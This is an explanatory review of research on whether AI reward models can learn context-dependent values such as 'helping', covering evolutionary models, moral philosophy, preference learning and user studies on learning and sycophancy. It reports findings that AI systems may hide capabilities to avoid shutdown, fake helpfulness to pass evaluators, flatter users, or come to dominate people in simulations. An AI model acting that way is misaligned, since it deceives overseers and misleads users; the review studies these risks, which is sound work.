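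Both papers assume that AI systems evolve in a way that resembles natural selection. Boudry and Friederich examine the limits of that idea in *The Selfish Machine?*, and Mohseni cites them when comparing developers' choices to domestication. A developer can retire a model for being dishonest even if it earns a lot of money. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that their model leaves out much of what AI companies do, and describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts.

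### Two simulations

*Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?* (Hu-Bolz and Stovold, 2025) models one user and one chatbot. It opens with a user who asks the chatbot because that is easier than finding things out for herself. She gets worse at finding things out, so she asks more often. The chatbot gains information about her and her surroundings, and she loses the ability to manage without it. The paper also considers whether the two can merge into a single individual, a possibility that *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Rainey and Hochberg, 2025) raises for humans and AI in general.

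The simulation is a game in which the user, the machine and the surroundings each move between two states, such as good and limited knowledge of a task. In the run that Hu-Bolz and Stovold call parasitic, they set the machine's influence on the user close to zero, and the user's state then affected the machine much more than the reverse. This run does not simulate growing reliance, and it measures the direction of influence, not whether the user ended up worse off. If the user loses nothing, an ecologist might call the relationship commensalism. The researchers also say they have not yet calibrated the model with real-world data.

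*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) proposes "conditional mutualism under governance", in which both sides gain and institutions keep the relationship reversible and open to challenge. In its simulations, an index of coexistence reached 0.991 with moderate governance, 0.320 with none and 0.352 with too much. Part of this difference arises because the index counts governance and AI development as good in themselves, so the score drops directly when governance is absent or strict enough to hold AI back. Still, human viability, a separate variable, also fell without governance.

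The outcome also depended on the starting point. Chakraborty ran the model from 1,225 combinations of initial AI development and governance. About 52.5% led to coexistence, 40.5% to domination by AI and 7% to a state with little benefit. More advanced AI at the start made domination more likely. Chakraborty presents these runs as tests of a stylized model, not measurements of real societies.

### Labels recorded while AI still depends on people

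In Mohseni's model, an AI system that cares about people and one that doesn't both leave people better off than before AI, as long as the systems depend on people and bargain weakly. Even the uncaring system gives people 72% of the resources. A judge who labels that "helping" is right about the outcome, but the caring system would get the same label, so the labels can't distinguish the two. If both systems become fully independent, the uncaring one has no reason to leave people anything. Bargaining fails and people's payoff drops to 0.32, while a sufficiently aligned system keeps it above 0.63.

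The behaviour itself changes here, as it does when a cleaner fish starts to bite, so this doesn't refute a fixed label for an act. Leaving 72% of the resources to people benefits people whether or not the AI depends on them. But it would be a mistake to infer from labelled acts that the system will keep helping. A developer who trains a model on such labels faces a distributional shift when the AI stops depending on people, and cannot collect examples from those later conditions in advance.

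Some acts may also have effects that a judge doesn't see. An AI that takes over running a chip factory may help the factory's owners, but it also removes one of the things AI needed people for, which slightly weakens everyone's bargaining position with AI. A judge who looked only at the factory would reasonably label the act "helping".

Helpful behaviour can also persist after the incentives for it have gone. Lo and Zhao simulated what happens when people stop restricting which AI systems may replicate. Over the first human generation, set at 50 AI generations, the average share of helpful actions stayed at or above 0.87 in all three cases. Someone testing the systems early on would therefore have found them mostly helpful, even though selection would eventually bring that share down to between 0.20 and 0.48.

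Punishing apparent selfishness too harshly can make good behaviour weaker evidence of real helpfulness. In another of Lo and Zhao's examples, evaluators misclassify 10% of systems and cut the replication of any system they judge selfish. Really helping reduces a system's growth by 10%, and faking it reduces growth by 15%. Cuts of about 12% to 56% favour systems that really help. With harsher cuts, the fakers do best, because evaluators still punish some helpful systems by mistake and never catch the fakers. The label "helping" would then be wrong from the start, even though the behaviour passed every test.

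A developer could record how much the AI depends on people as part of the context for each label. Mohseni recommends tracking how much of what AI systems need, such as labour, chips and power, still requires people. That could warn a developer that old labels were becoming unreliable. Testing the systems might not reveal this, because Mohseni also shows that aligned and misaligned systems alike do best by hiding what they can do if people would shut down any AI they knew to be highly capable and hiding is easy enough.

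## Can a model learn a value whose sign depends on context?

A model could easily learn when one yeast strain helps the other, because that depends only on the supply of amino acids. Words like "helping" and "exploiting" may be harder to learn. Some philosophers doubt that any description in neutral terms can capture when a moral word applies. Others reply that people learn these words from a limited number of examples, so there must be a pattern to learn. Even if there is, a model can learn it only if its training data include the facts the pattern depends on.

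### Reasons that change sides

Jonathan Dancy is a leading defender of *moral particularism*, the view that good moral judgement doesn't depend on principles. His central claim in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* is the *holism of reasons*, the idea that a fact that counts in favour of an act in one case may count against it in another, or not count at all.

Dancy's first example is about belief. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to think it is red. But if someone has taken a drug that swaps red and blue in everything they see, the red appearance is a reason to think the thing is blue. It no longer supports "red" at all, not even as a weak reason that the drug outweighs. Similarly, the fact that an act is illegal usually counts against it, but can count in its favour for someone protesting against a law that should not exist.

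A sign change in the overall outcome doesn't show that any individual reason changed sign. In rich medium, the Leu⁻ yeast strain harms the Trp⁻ strain on balance, but the tryptophan it leaks still speeds Trp⁻ growth slightly, and crowding still slows that growth. Each effect has the same direction in every medium, and only the total changes sign. Philosophers distinguish *absolute* principles, which give an overall verdict, from *contributory* ones, which describe what one consideration adds. The yeast are a counterexample to the absolute principle that Leu⁻ helps Trp⁻, but not to the contributory principle that leaked tryptophan helps. Dancy thinks morality needs neither kind of principle.

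The essay example fits either description. Suppose that having the assistant do the task is worth +1 to a user who needs only the text and −10 to one who needs the practice, and that being taught is worth 0 to both. Let $d$ be 1 if the assistant does the task, and let $s$ be 1 if the user needs the practice:

$$\text{value} = d\,(1-11s) = d - 11\,ds$$

In the first form, doing the task switches from good to bad, as Dancy would describe it. In the second, doing the task always adds 1 and losing needed practice always subtracts 11. The two forms are the same function, so a model that learns one learns the other. A model that gave $d$ and $s$ separate fixed weights couldn't learn it, because doing the task would then be worth the same to everyone. But neural networks can learn how inputs interact, and this interaction is very simple, so holism alone is no obstacle to training.

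Holism doesn't rule out principles either, according to critics described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016). Kant arguably thought that making someone happy counts in favour of an act only if the act is consistent with the moral law, and otherwise doesn't count, so the reason's force varies according to a rule. Some of Dancy's opponents build the context into the reason itself, as the second form of the equation does, so that its force never varies. One objection is that a reason containing enough context may seldom occur twice. A developer would have the same problem. "Loses needed practice" applies to many students, so a model can learn from examples how much harm it does, but a feature specific to one boy, one teacher and one week of term may never appear in the data again.

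### Does cruelty have a shape?

The philosopher John McDowell raised a different difficulty in 1981. He argued that there may be no neutral description that covers all cruel acts and nothing else, a problem philosophers call *shapelessness*. An outsider who doesn't see why cruelty matters might try to learn the concept from a list of cruel acts described in neutral terms, such as kicking a dog, reading a boy's diary aloud to his classmates and leaving a letter unanswered. If no such description exists, the outsider could memorize the list and still be unable to classify the next case.

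Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* separates two versions of the claim that values are shapeless. The weaker one is that no neutral description is part of the meaning of "cruel", so someone can know the word without being able to give one. The stronger one is that cruel acts share no neutral similarity at all, not even one that people could discover by investigation. Only the stronger version would leave a model with no pattern to find in neutral descriptions, and Väyrynen found no direct argument for it in the literature. The strongest conclusion Väyrynen had seen defended was that values may be shapeless for all we know, which leaves open that they are not. Väyrynen also argues that shapelessness is not special to values. Cases of pain or belief, for instance, may have nothing in common that anyone could describe without psychological words.

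Before a developer trains a language model on labels, the model has learned to predict a vast amount of text in which people call acts cruel, excuse them and argue about them, so it isn't in the outsider's position. Even if McDowell is right about neutral descriptions, a model could still learn from how people talk about acts to sort them roughly as people do.

Philosophers on both sides usually accept that two acts can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. So a table listing every possible act in full detail, with a verdict beside each, would contain no contradictions. They generally agree that this table wouldn't count as a principle, because it would be full of irrelevant detail and explain nothing. It wouldn't help a developer either, because any training set contains a tiny fraction of the rows, and the developer can't fill in the rest just by knowing that the table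 exists.

### The argument from finite examples

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith defend the existence of patterns in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, first published in 2000. They describe someone who hears that an act broke a promise and judges it wrong. The person then learns that the act was necessary to save a life and decides it was right, but returns to the first verdict after learning that many more people died as a result. Each change of judgement responds to a fact that anyone could state without moral words.

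As Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, reconstructs it, their main argument has three steps:

1. People can correctly apply moral concepts to cases they have never met.
2. They learned these concepts from a finite number of examples.
3. The best explanation is that they picked up a pattern that the cases share.

The pattern may be enormously complex. Games, for instance, may share no single feature, but each might have at least one from a limited list.

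Developers can't assume that people judge consistently. Pitis and colleagues cite studies in which human judges agreed only about 65% of the time on which of two options was better, when guessing would give 50%. Tsu mentions an objection from experimental work on ethics that people may have only incoherent tendencies to judge one way or another. But some of the disagreement must come from missing context, for example when judges imagine different users.

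The second step is hard to dispute, and it applies to models as well as people. Tsu objects mostly to the third step. One of these objections comes from Jay Garfield, who argued that people could learn a pattern only if it were short and clear. Nobody has produced a convincing short formula even for "game". But neural networks learn by adjusting billions of numbers and can learn patterns that nobody has managed to write down, so the lack of a short formula is weak evidence that there is no pattern.

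Other objections offer different accounts of what people learn. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people identify a robin as a bird faster than a penguin, which suggests that they compare new cases with typical ones. In John Horty's account, people use defaults, such as assuming that a bird flies until they hear that it is a penguin. Neither account requires a feature that all birds share, but a model could still learn patterns like "similar enough to a typical bird" and "flies unless it is a penguin". Both accounts also suggest that the model might go wrong on unusual cases. If most people who request essays need only the text, it might wrongly assume that the schoolboy does too.

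The last alternative, based on McDowell, is that the pattern lies in how people respond to acts rather than in the acts themselves. Tsu's example is an elderly man who dresses in colourful costumes and dances for his aged parents. A Chinese observer would recognize filial piety. A foreigner could watch several such performances and notice what they have in common, but still not see why anyone calls them pious. A model could learn to predict what the Chinese observer would say, but its labels would record one community's responses and might be wrong for another.

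The argument therefore supports only the conclusion that a model has something to learn if people label new cases predictably. It doesn't guarantee that the model will learn the same pattern as the people, because any finite set of examples fits many patterns. Philosophers illustrate this with "grue", an invented word that applies to green things examined up to today and to blue things examined later. No observation made so far can distinguish "this is green" from "this is grue". Similarly, labels recorded while AI depends on people fit both "this system helps people" and "this system helps people as long as it needs them".

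### Learning a pattern without being able to state it

People often learn patterns that they can't put into words. *Rules*, a paper on neural networks and moral knowledge, gives the examples of basketball, piano and chess, where it is surprisingly difficult to write down rules that would make someone who followed them a skilled player. Rules may still exist in such cases. For example, most people can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical even if they can't name the rule it breaks.

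A model can learn a pattern that a person may be unable to state as a rule. In one sense the pattern is already stated, because the model's weights and the instructions for running it are a finite formula that turns inputs into scores, but nobody can read that formula as a rule or use it to explain why a verdict is right.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge's argument that a person who could judge reliably in every new situation would need at least an implicit grasp of principles without exceptions. It also gives the critics' reply that actual moral wisdom may be more limited, a skill that covers a wide range of cases but can fail in utterly novel ones. A model with that kind of skill would do well in testing but might fail under distributional shift. Its developer would have no rule to inspect and would have to rely largely on test cases,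 which don't include circumstances nobody thought of.

Some philosophers propose principles with built-in exceptions. Mark Lance and Margaret Little hold that lying is wrong under normal conditions, which exclude games where bluffing is part of the fun. "Writing the essay helps under normal conditions" is a similar rule. It is easy to state, but whoever applies it still has to recognize when conditions aren't normal.

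Dancy thinks that almost all words like "just" and "courageous", even when they apply to an act, can count for it in one case and against it in another. Rebecca Stangl agrees about virtues. Mercy, for example, can make a decision worse by making it unjust. But she argues that vices always count against an act. Always rewarding a model for helping would therefore be risky, because the person getting the help might be a burglar. If exploiting, in the sense of taking unfair advantage, works like a vice, a developer could always penalize it, but would still need context to tell which acts are exploitative.

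### What a comparison leaves out

The people judging the broken promise were able to change their minds because they learned more facts. A model trained on their verdicts without those facts would get conflicting labels for the same input. Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out what a reward model learns from such data.

They imagine a company whose assistant helps high school students apply to college. The company asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from high-income families and prefer other content, so training teaches the assistant to mention the grant less. This is marginally better for the majority and much worse for students who need the grant to afford college. Family income affects users' answers, but the reward model never receives that information.

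The essay values from earlier show how large the error can be. Suppose that 80% of users need only the text and 20% need the practice:

| Policy | Needs only the text (80%) | Needs the practice (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always do the task | +1 | −10 | −1.2 |
| Always teach | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Choose by context | +1 | 0 | 0.8 |

If each user picks the response that is better for them, 80 in 100 comparisons favour doing the task. A Bradley-Terry reward model fits these comparisons best by scoring doing the task $\ln(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$ higher than teaching. The assistant then learns to do the task for everyone, even though teaching everyone would be better on average.

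Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because the lead would be 1.39 whether the students lost 1 or 1,000. Doing the task is the better policy only if more than 10 in 11 users (about 91%) need just the text, but the comparisons favour it as soon as more than half do. Noisy choices don't solve the problem either. If users choose with the Bradley-Terry probabilities for their own situation, the comparisons still favour doing the task by about 58 to 42.

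The error arises because users know their own situations, but the reward model doesn't have that information. A contractor who knew only the odds and weighed them properly would choose teaching every time. If the contractor instead pictured the typical user, they would always choose the finished essay, which is worse than the 80 to 20 split because the data would contain no sign of the minority.

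### Ranking by Borda count

With more than two responses, the learned ranking follows a voting rule called the *Borda count*. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of responses and $p(a,b)$ the probability that a judge prefers $a$ to $b$, averaged over the hidden context. The Borda count of a response is its average chance of winning a comparison:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

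Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard preference learning scores one response above another exactly when its Borda count is higher. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model flexible enough to give each response any score. In the essay case, doing the task has a Borda count of 0.65 and teaching has 0.35, with a comparison of a response with itself counted as one half.

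The ranking can therefore depend on which other responses are in the data. Add a refusal, worth −1 to everyone. Users who need the text rank the finished essay first, teaching second and the refusal last. Students who need the practice rank teaching first, the refusal second and the finished essay last. Doing the task still wins, with 0.70 against 0.57 for teaching. But if the data contain four equally unhelpful refusals instead of one, teaching wins:

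$$BC(\text{do}) = \frac{0.5+0.8+4(0.8)}{6} = 0.75 \qquad BC(\text{teach}) = \frac{0.5+0.2+4(1)}{6} \approx 0.78$$

Nobody's interests have changed. Teaching has moved ahead because everyone does better with it than with a refusal, and the comparison now includes more refusals.

Judges can exploit this rule by misreporting their preferences. If the 80% who want the text pretended to prefer a refusal to being taught, teaching's count would fall to 0.25 and the finished essay would rank first again. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that judges who understand how a developer will use their answers may have an incentive to do this.

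Preference learning does rank responses by average value in some cases, such as when hidden context independently adds the same kind of random variation to the value of each response. The essay case doesn't meet this condition because context changes the value of doing the task but not the value of teaching.

No algorithm can solve this problem in general from comparisons alone. Suppose the students lose 1 instead of 10. Doing the task now averages 0.6, which is better than teaching, but every user makes the same choices as before. An algorithm therefore receives identical data in both cases and must give the same ranking, which is wrong in one of them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

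Asking judges for numbers rather than choices would in principle avoid this problem. A model fitted to numerical ratings by least squares converges on the average, which here is −1.2, so it would favour teaching. But this requires people to report the size of their gains and losses honestly and on a common scale. Giving more weight to extreme ratings would help the students who need the Pell Grant, but Siththaranjan and colleagues caution that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Even with perfect ratings, the average user would get only 0, compared with 0.8 if the model chose by context.

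### Learning a range of scores

*Distributional preference learning*, which Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, gives each response a range of possible scores instead of one. In its simpler version, the reward model predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each response. The chance that $a$ beats $b$ is then

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

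where $\Phi$ is the cumulative probability of the normal distribution. A second version, called categorical, assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores. A wide range marks a response whose value seems to depend on something the model hasn't received.

The researchers tested this on a dataset in which some judges had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The data given to the reward models did not show which criterion each judge had used. The researchers then tested the models on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving harmful answers, and counted how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. They also counted how often each model's scores matched human judgments about which of two responses to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

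| Reward model | Judgements used in training | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Categorical | both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious version judges each response by the first percentile of its score range. Learning the range alone did not reduce the preference for harmful answers. The categorical model did slightly worse than the standard one until the researchers used the cautious version. The other distributional model improved less, from 30.5% to 20.3%, and lost two percentage points on helpfulness. The researchers tested the reward models, not assistants trained with them.

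The ranges also showed that context was missing. In the version with means and standard deviations, the visible text accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the model learned only from helpfulness judgements, 77% with only harmlessness judgements, and 53% with both. A developer could use a drop like that as a warning, although it wouldn't show which context was missing.

In the essay example, a cautious model that had learned the ranges correctly would choose to teach everyone, which raises the average from −1.2 to 0. But it would also choose teaching if the students lost only 1, even though doing the task would then be better on average. It learns from the same comparisons as a standard reward model, so it can't measure how bad the bad cases are.

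### Giving the reward model the context

To reach 0.8, the assistant has to find out which kind of user it is dealing with. Pitis and colleagues split this into working out the context and then judging the responses within it. Let $\Delta_c$ be the true lead of one response over another in context $c$, let $\hat\Delta$ stand for the model's estimates, and let $\hat c$ be the context it guesses. Then

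$$\big|\Delta_c-\hat\Delta_{\hat c}\big| \;\le\; \underbrace{\big|\Delta_c-\hat\Delta_c\big|}_{\text{misjudging the true context}} + \underbrace{\big|\hat\Delta_c-\hat\Delta_{\hat c}\big|}_{\text{guessing the wrong context}}$$

Doing the task is worth 1 more than teaching for the museum writer and 10 less for the schoolboy. A model that has learned both values but misclassifies the schoolboy as a museum writer makes no error of the first kind, but makes an error of 11 of the second kind because it uses +1 instead of −10. Estimating the probability of each context is safer, but the probabilities need to be fairly accurate. If 20% of users need the practice and the model estimates 5%, it calculates that doing the task is better than teaching by 0.45 on average, when it is actually worse by 1.2. It therefore does the task when it should teach.

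Models can learn to judge according to context, even when a change of context reverses the verdict. Pitis and colleagues tested this with their dataset of preferences that reverse with the context, so no model can beat chance without seeing it. They fine-tuned a small reward model on about 34,000 examples, some of them from another dataset. When the context was a short criterion, such as a request for verified nutritional facts, the model's accuracy on new prompts rose from 86.7% to 98.5%. When the context was a scenario from which the model had to infer what mattered, accuracy rose from 74.9% to 96.2%. OpenAI's much larger GPT-4 Turbo, without this training, scored 90.1% with criteria and 74.8% with scenarios.

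These contexts were easier than many real ones. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the examples, and the researchers designed the process to make the right answer clear once the context was known. People who checked 100 examples of each type agreed with at least 95% of the labels. The skill carried over only partly to another team's dataset, where the context was a set of instructions to the assistant. The fine-tuned model scored 78.7% on that dataset, up from 67.9% before fine-tuning.

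A reward model can also receive the context and fail to use it. The researchers told several models that they wanted examples of bad answers, so poor responses should get higher ratings. On one dataset, the ratings from a small version of Meta's Llama 3 still matched the original preferences 86.5% of the time, when nearly all of them should have reversed. The fine-tuned model's ratings matched 29.3% of the time on that dataset, but 51.8% on a second one. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones probably follow such instructions more reliably. The test is still worth repeating on any reward model, because one trained to rate polished essays highly might keep doing so after being told that the user is a student.

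Guessing the context worked less well than using a context that was given. Pitis and colleagues took real users' choices between chatbot answers and had GPT-4 write a plausible context for each. When GPT-4 saw only the prompt and the two answers, its contexts raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy from 77.2% to only 78.1%. When it also saw which answer the user had chosen, accuracy rose to 90.9%. Those contexts may have revealed the user's choice, so the 90.9% result doesn't show that a model could find the right context in practice.

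Several choices by the same user are more informative. The researchers made up five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo label the test examples as each user would. Without a profile, the fine-tuned model agreed with these labels 52.8% of the time on average, and only 31.3% for one user, whose tastes were nearly the opposite of what the model assumed. A profile inferred from two of a user's choices raised the average to 63.7%, and one based on 32 choices raised it to 76.2%. With the true profile, the average was 80.3%. But choices show what someone likes, which may not be what is good for them, so if the schoolboy picks the finished essay 32 times, his inferred profile will favor finished essays.

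### Context that nobody has yet

The assistant could ask what the essay is for. In the example, asking is worthwhile if the burden of answering reduces the average user's benefit by less than 0.8. Some students will lie. If a share $f$ of those who need the practice claim to need only the text, the average benefit falls to $0.8-2f$. Ignoring the small burden of answering, asking is still better than teaching everyone if fewer than 40% of those students lie.

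Other context is present when a judge assigns the label but is not recorded in the data. For instance, two judges may interpret their instructions differently, and the developer may not know. Siththaranjan and colleagues present their method partly as a way to handle such cases. A developer could also ask judges to describe the user they had in mind, which would turn some of this context into an input.

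Neither approach works for facts that nobody knows at the time. Suppose the assistant has learned that a user is a student. Some students will study the finished essay and gain 1, while others will hand it in and lose 10. This user may not have decided yet. If half do each, giving out the essay averages −4.5 and teaching is better. If 95% study it, the average is +0.45 and the essay is better. An amoeba carrying food bacteria is in a similar position, because the bacteria's value depends on where the amoeba's spores will land.

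A developer could label each conversation by what happened later, but the assistant would still have to respond to the next student without knowing what that student will do. It can learn at most the average result for users who look the same at the time. To estimate that average, the developer needs to know how much the students gained or lost, because recording only "helped" or "harmed" would repeat the mistake of the 80 to 20 comparison.

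Even a long follow-up would not show how well each student would have written without the assistant. In the theorem by Richens and colleagues, factual objectives leave out this same comparison. Researchers can estimate the average difference by assigning some students to use an assistant and others to work without one.

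## Studies of users: when the same assistant helps on one measure and harms on another

In several experiments, researchers gave an assistant to some people and not others, or gave different people different versions of it. In some, the assistant improved one outcome and worsened another, and the improvement tended to appear first. Companies that run assistants have also published records of how people use and rate them. Both kinds of evidence matter to a developer who trains on user ratings, because users give those ratings straight away, when any harm may not have appeared yet.

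### Practice scores and exam scores

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested chatbots on nearly a thousand high school students learning mathematics. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports that the experiment ran in about fifty classrooms of a large school in Turkey in autumn 2023, over four 90-minute sessions. One group practised with GPT Base, which worked like the ordinary ChatGPT. Another practised with GPT Tutor, which also ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 but had instructions meant to protect learning. It gave hints without giving away the answer, according to the broadcaster KQED. A third group had no chatbot. All the students later took an exam without AI.

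Here are the average grades, with the group that never had a chatbot set to 100:

| Group | Practice | Later exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 100 | 100 |
| GPT Base | 148 | 83 |
| GPT Tutor | 227 | about 100 |

Students given the chatbot GPT Base did better than the comparison group while they had it and worse once they lost it. Bastani and colleagues think these students used it as a crutch. The students would have been poor judges of this, since Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, reports that those who used AI were too optimistic about their learning.

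The practice scores ranked the two chatbots correctly, since GPT Tutor beat GPT Base both in practice and on the exam, but they were misleading about whether GPT Base was better than no chatbot. Preference pairs can likewise rank two responses correctly and still mislead about whether either is better than no help.

The exam may not be the right measure, and there is no agreed way to combine practice and exam grades. Someone who will always have a chatbot may not miss the skill. Similarly, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) doesn't count it as disempowering when a person who has GPS can no longer navigate by the stars. Bastani and colleagues argue that chatbots make mistakes, so people need enough skill to check them. If so, the exam measures something that students will need even when they have a chatbot.

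### Learning a new tool at work

Adults can lose out in the same way. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 people who regularly wrote code in Python, most of them freelance or professional developers. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio, a code library none of them had used. Half could use an assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

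The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz. Shen and Tamkin call this a 17% difference, although 4.15 is about 15% of 27. Anthropic, which makes Claude and employs Tamkin, gives the averages in its summary of the study as 50% with AI and 67% without. The gap was 0.74 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average participant without AI did better than about 77% of those who had it.

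Participants with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All 26 participants with AI completed the second task, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time. In an earlier pilot with 20 people, the AI group was clearly faster. Many pilot participants without AI got stuck on ordinary Python syntax unrelated to Trio, so the researchers added syntax hints before the main study. The time an assistant saves therefore depends partly on how many other obstacles the task contains.

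Participants with AI found the tasks easier but reported learning less than the other group did. Unlike the students in Turkey, they seem to have had some awareness that they were learning less.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the people with AI by how they had used it:

| Pattern of use | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
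| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had the AI repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had the AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The first and last patterns began in nearly the same way, with a request for code and a working answer. They differed in what people did next, and one group averaged 39% on the quiz while the other averaged 86%. A judge who saw only the opening exchange would have to give both the same label. However, the last group had only two people, and participants chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious ones might have scored well anyway. We therefore can't conclude from the table that asking follow-up questions caused the higher scores.

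Shen and Tamkin also had trouble finding a comparison group that worked without AI. In the first pilot, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter did so in the second despite stricter warnings. They then switched to another recruitment platform, where they could check screen recordings.

The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it doesn't measure how much participants remembered a month later. GPT-4o is also an old model now. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with tools that write code without needing a carefully worded question, because writing the question makes people think about the task.

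### Later studies of learning

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports the same pattern in an experiment with logic puzzles. Participants took a test without AI, worked through a phase in which they might be able to request it, and then took another test without it. People used AI more when it cost them less, and those who requested it did worse on the second test. Since participants chose whether to ask, some of that difference may come from weaker solvers asking more often.

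Other trials found that AI helped students learn. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* studied 274 people doing mathematics problems. Those who received help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who received none. In *GPT-4 as a Homework Tutor in Schools Can Improve Learning Outcomes* (2024), students at an Italian high school learned slightly more with an interactive tutor. They also felt better supported, and all those staying at the school wanted to keep the tutor. From their approval alone, one could have correctly guessed that it helped them learn, but not that the gain was small.

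These differences between trials suggest that the assistant's design matters, as it did in Turkey. Which other conditions matter is less clear. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant differences by subject, length of use, type of task or model version. It could have missed such differences, because dividing studies into groups leaves few in each. Still, the result is a reason not to generalize from a single trial in which the effect changed sign with, say, longer use or harder tasks.

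### Four weeks with a chatbot

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues, including OpenAI staff, asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined a mode (text, neutral voice or more emotionally expressive voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen). Participants filled in questionnaires about loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, which means excessive or compulsive use with bad consequences.

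The table shows how three of the conditions differed from the alternatives at the end, after the researchers adjusted for starting levels and daily time with the chatbot. A negative number is an improvement:

| Comparison | Loneliness | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice, compared with text | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Expressive voice, compared with text | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
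| Personal topics, compared with free choice | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |

These effects are small for scales that run from 1 to 4 or 5. People who discussed personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but slightly less dependent than those who chose their own topics, with both outcomes measured at the same time. To call personal conversations "helping" or "harming", a judge would have to decide how much loneliness matters relative to dependence.

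The advantages of voice also faded with longer daily use. Among heavier users, those with the neutral voice socialized less and reported more problematic use than those with text. Across all conditions, people who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the study lonelier, more dependent and less sociable than lighter users who had started at the same level.

This doesn't establish that a little use helps and a lot harms, because the study didn't assign participants to light or heavy use, and people whose month was going badly may have talked to the chatbot more. Adjusting for daily time can also distort the comparisons between conditions, because the conditions affected how long people used the chatbot. People averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text and 6.2 with the expressive voice, so comparing people who spent six minutes a day means comparing unusually keen text users with typical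 voice users.

Whether the chatbot seems to help also depends on the baseline. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, as did time with other people, but heavier users were lonelier than lighter users. Neither comparison shows how people would have felt without a chatbot, because every participant had one. Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain the overall changes.

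### Advice that takes the user's side

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to say what pleases the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied a form of it in which an assistant tells people they behaved well. They first collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In every case, the community had decided that the poster was in the wrong. Eleven AI models took the poster's side in 51% of cases on average. The team ran these tests in 2025, so the figure may not hold for current models.

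The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. According to a 2025 preprint of the work, one version of GPT-4o was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other was instructed to treat them as the opposite.

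| Experiment | People | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, varying whether the reply seemed to come from a person or an AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Among participants who received disapproval from the AI, 75% apologized or admitted fault in their messages to the other person, compared with 50% of those who received approval. Yet participants rated the approving replies 9 to 15% higher in quality than the disapproving ones, trusted the approving AI more, and were about 13% more willing to use it again.

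People trusted replies less when they thought an AI had written them, but the approval influenced them just as much. They also didn't seem to notice the flattery. In the preprint, participants described the approving and disapproving chatbots as objective or fair about equally often.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version to compare with. They tried neutral replies, but people often took them as approval. In the live chat, the two groups ended about one point apart on the seven-point scale for being in the right. The approving chatbot might have raised people's confidence by a point, the disapproving one might have lowered it by a point, or each might have accounted for part of the gap. So the experiments show that the two kinds of reply have different effects, but not how either compares with getting no advice.

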